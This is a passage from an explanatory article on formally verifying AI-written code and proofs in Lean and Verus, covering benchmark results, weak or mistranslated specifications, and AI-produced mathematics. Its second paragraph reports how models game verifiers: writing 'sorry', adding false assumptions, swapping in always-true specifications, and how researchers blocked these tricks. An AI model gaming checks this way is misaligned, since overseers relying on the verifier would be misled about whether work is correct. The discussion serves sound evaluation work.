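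Most of the vericoding tasks have solutions under 100 lines, and longer solutions were more likely to fail. But models have since handled much larger programs. In a talk titled *Lean*, de Moura (2026), the language's chief architect, describes how a general-purpose AI model translated zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean and then proved the new code correct for every possible input. The model had no special training in proving theorems. Together with the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, this suggests that the 2025 scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do now.

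Models will also cheat if the rules let them. In Lean, a model can write "sorry" in place of a proof, and in Verus, it can add a false assumption, after which the verifier will accept any conclusion. A model could also replace the specification with one that is always true. Bursuc and colleagues blocked these tricks by searching the answers for forbidden commands and not letting the models change the specification. They expected a subtler trick, in which a model would comment out the specification by opening a comment before it and closing it afterwards, but no model tried this.

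### Whether the statement says what somebody meant

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Suppose the subscription service specifies that its scheduler must trigger a renewal whenever the local clock shows the renewal time. When the clocks go back, that time can occur twice, and the faulty scheduler triggers a renewal each time, as specified. A verifier would accept the scheduler, and the customer would still pay twice.

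Someone might then add a requirement that no customer pay twice for the same renewal. This is sensible, but a program that never charges anyone also satisfies it. Specifications are often too weak in this way because people leave out requirements that seem too obvious to mention.

Bursuc and colleagues checked for such problems by hand in a random sample of successful solutions, five for each combination of language and source. About 9 percent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 percent were poor translations from a different language or from a description in ordinary words. So roughly a quarter of the proofs were valid but proved something other than what the original task required. The rate may be lower for the whole collection, since weak specifications are easier to satisfy and so more likely to be among the successes.

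When the specification was too weak, models sometimes gave a trivial solution. Bursuc and colleagues don't count this as cheating, because the solution met the specification. Adding a plain-language description of the task didn't significantly improve the models' success rate. But that rate depended only on the formal specification, so it didn't measure whether the descriptions brought solutions closer to what people wanted.

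Mathematicians have the same problem with formal theorems. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but the Lean version allows zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove the false statement, and the failed attempts would eventually reveal the error. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. If someone wrote that the theorem holds whenever n is both at least 3 and less than 3, Lean would accept a very short proof, because no such n exists.

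Xena applies this question to the hundreds of mathematical papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 45 percent came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. But of the 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code covered the main results, so a reader who assumes it does misunderstands what Lean checked.

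A similar gap appeared in December, when OpenAI posted six papers arguing that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. The conjecture says that any space with the overall form of a four-dimensional sphere is equivalent to it in a stricter, smooth sense. Lean accepted a proof that one exception exists, which is enough to refute it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the papers go further and claim infinitely many exceptions.

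An expert can usually tell easily whether a short formal statement matches the intended one, but a short statement can depend on long definitions. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions and supporting code beyond Lean's standard mathematics library. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-written library. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the most complicated definitions carefully.

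According to Xena, the proof is the best evidence that those definitions are right. If a group on the list were defined wrongly, the list would probably be incomplete and the theorem false, so nobody could have proved it. This is good evidence against some errors, but it wouldn't reveal one that made the theorem too weak. For instance, a definition of "simple group" that accidentally excluded some simple groups would make the classification easier to prove.

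Tests can help find weak specifications. Some of the vericoding tasks come with example inputs and correct outputs, which Bursuc and colleagues hid from the models so that they couldn't write programs just to pass the tests. If a program meets its specification but fails such a test, the specification left something out. A programmer can also try a specification on a deliberately useless program, such as a billing system that never charges anybody. If the verifier accepts that program, the specification is too weak. But somebody has to think of the useless program, and the easiest ones to think of rarely cause trouble in practice.
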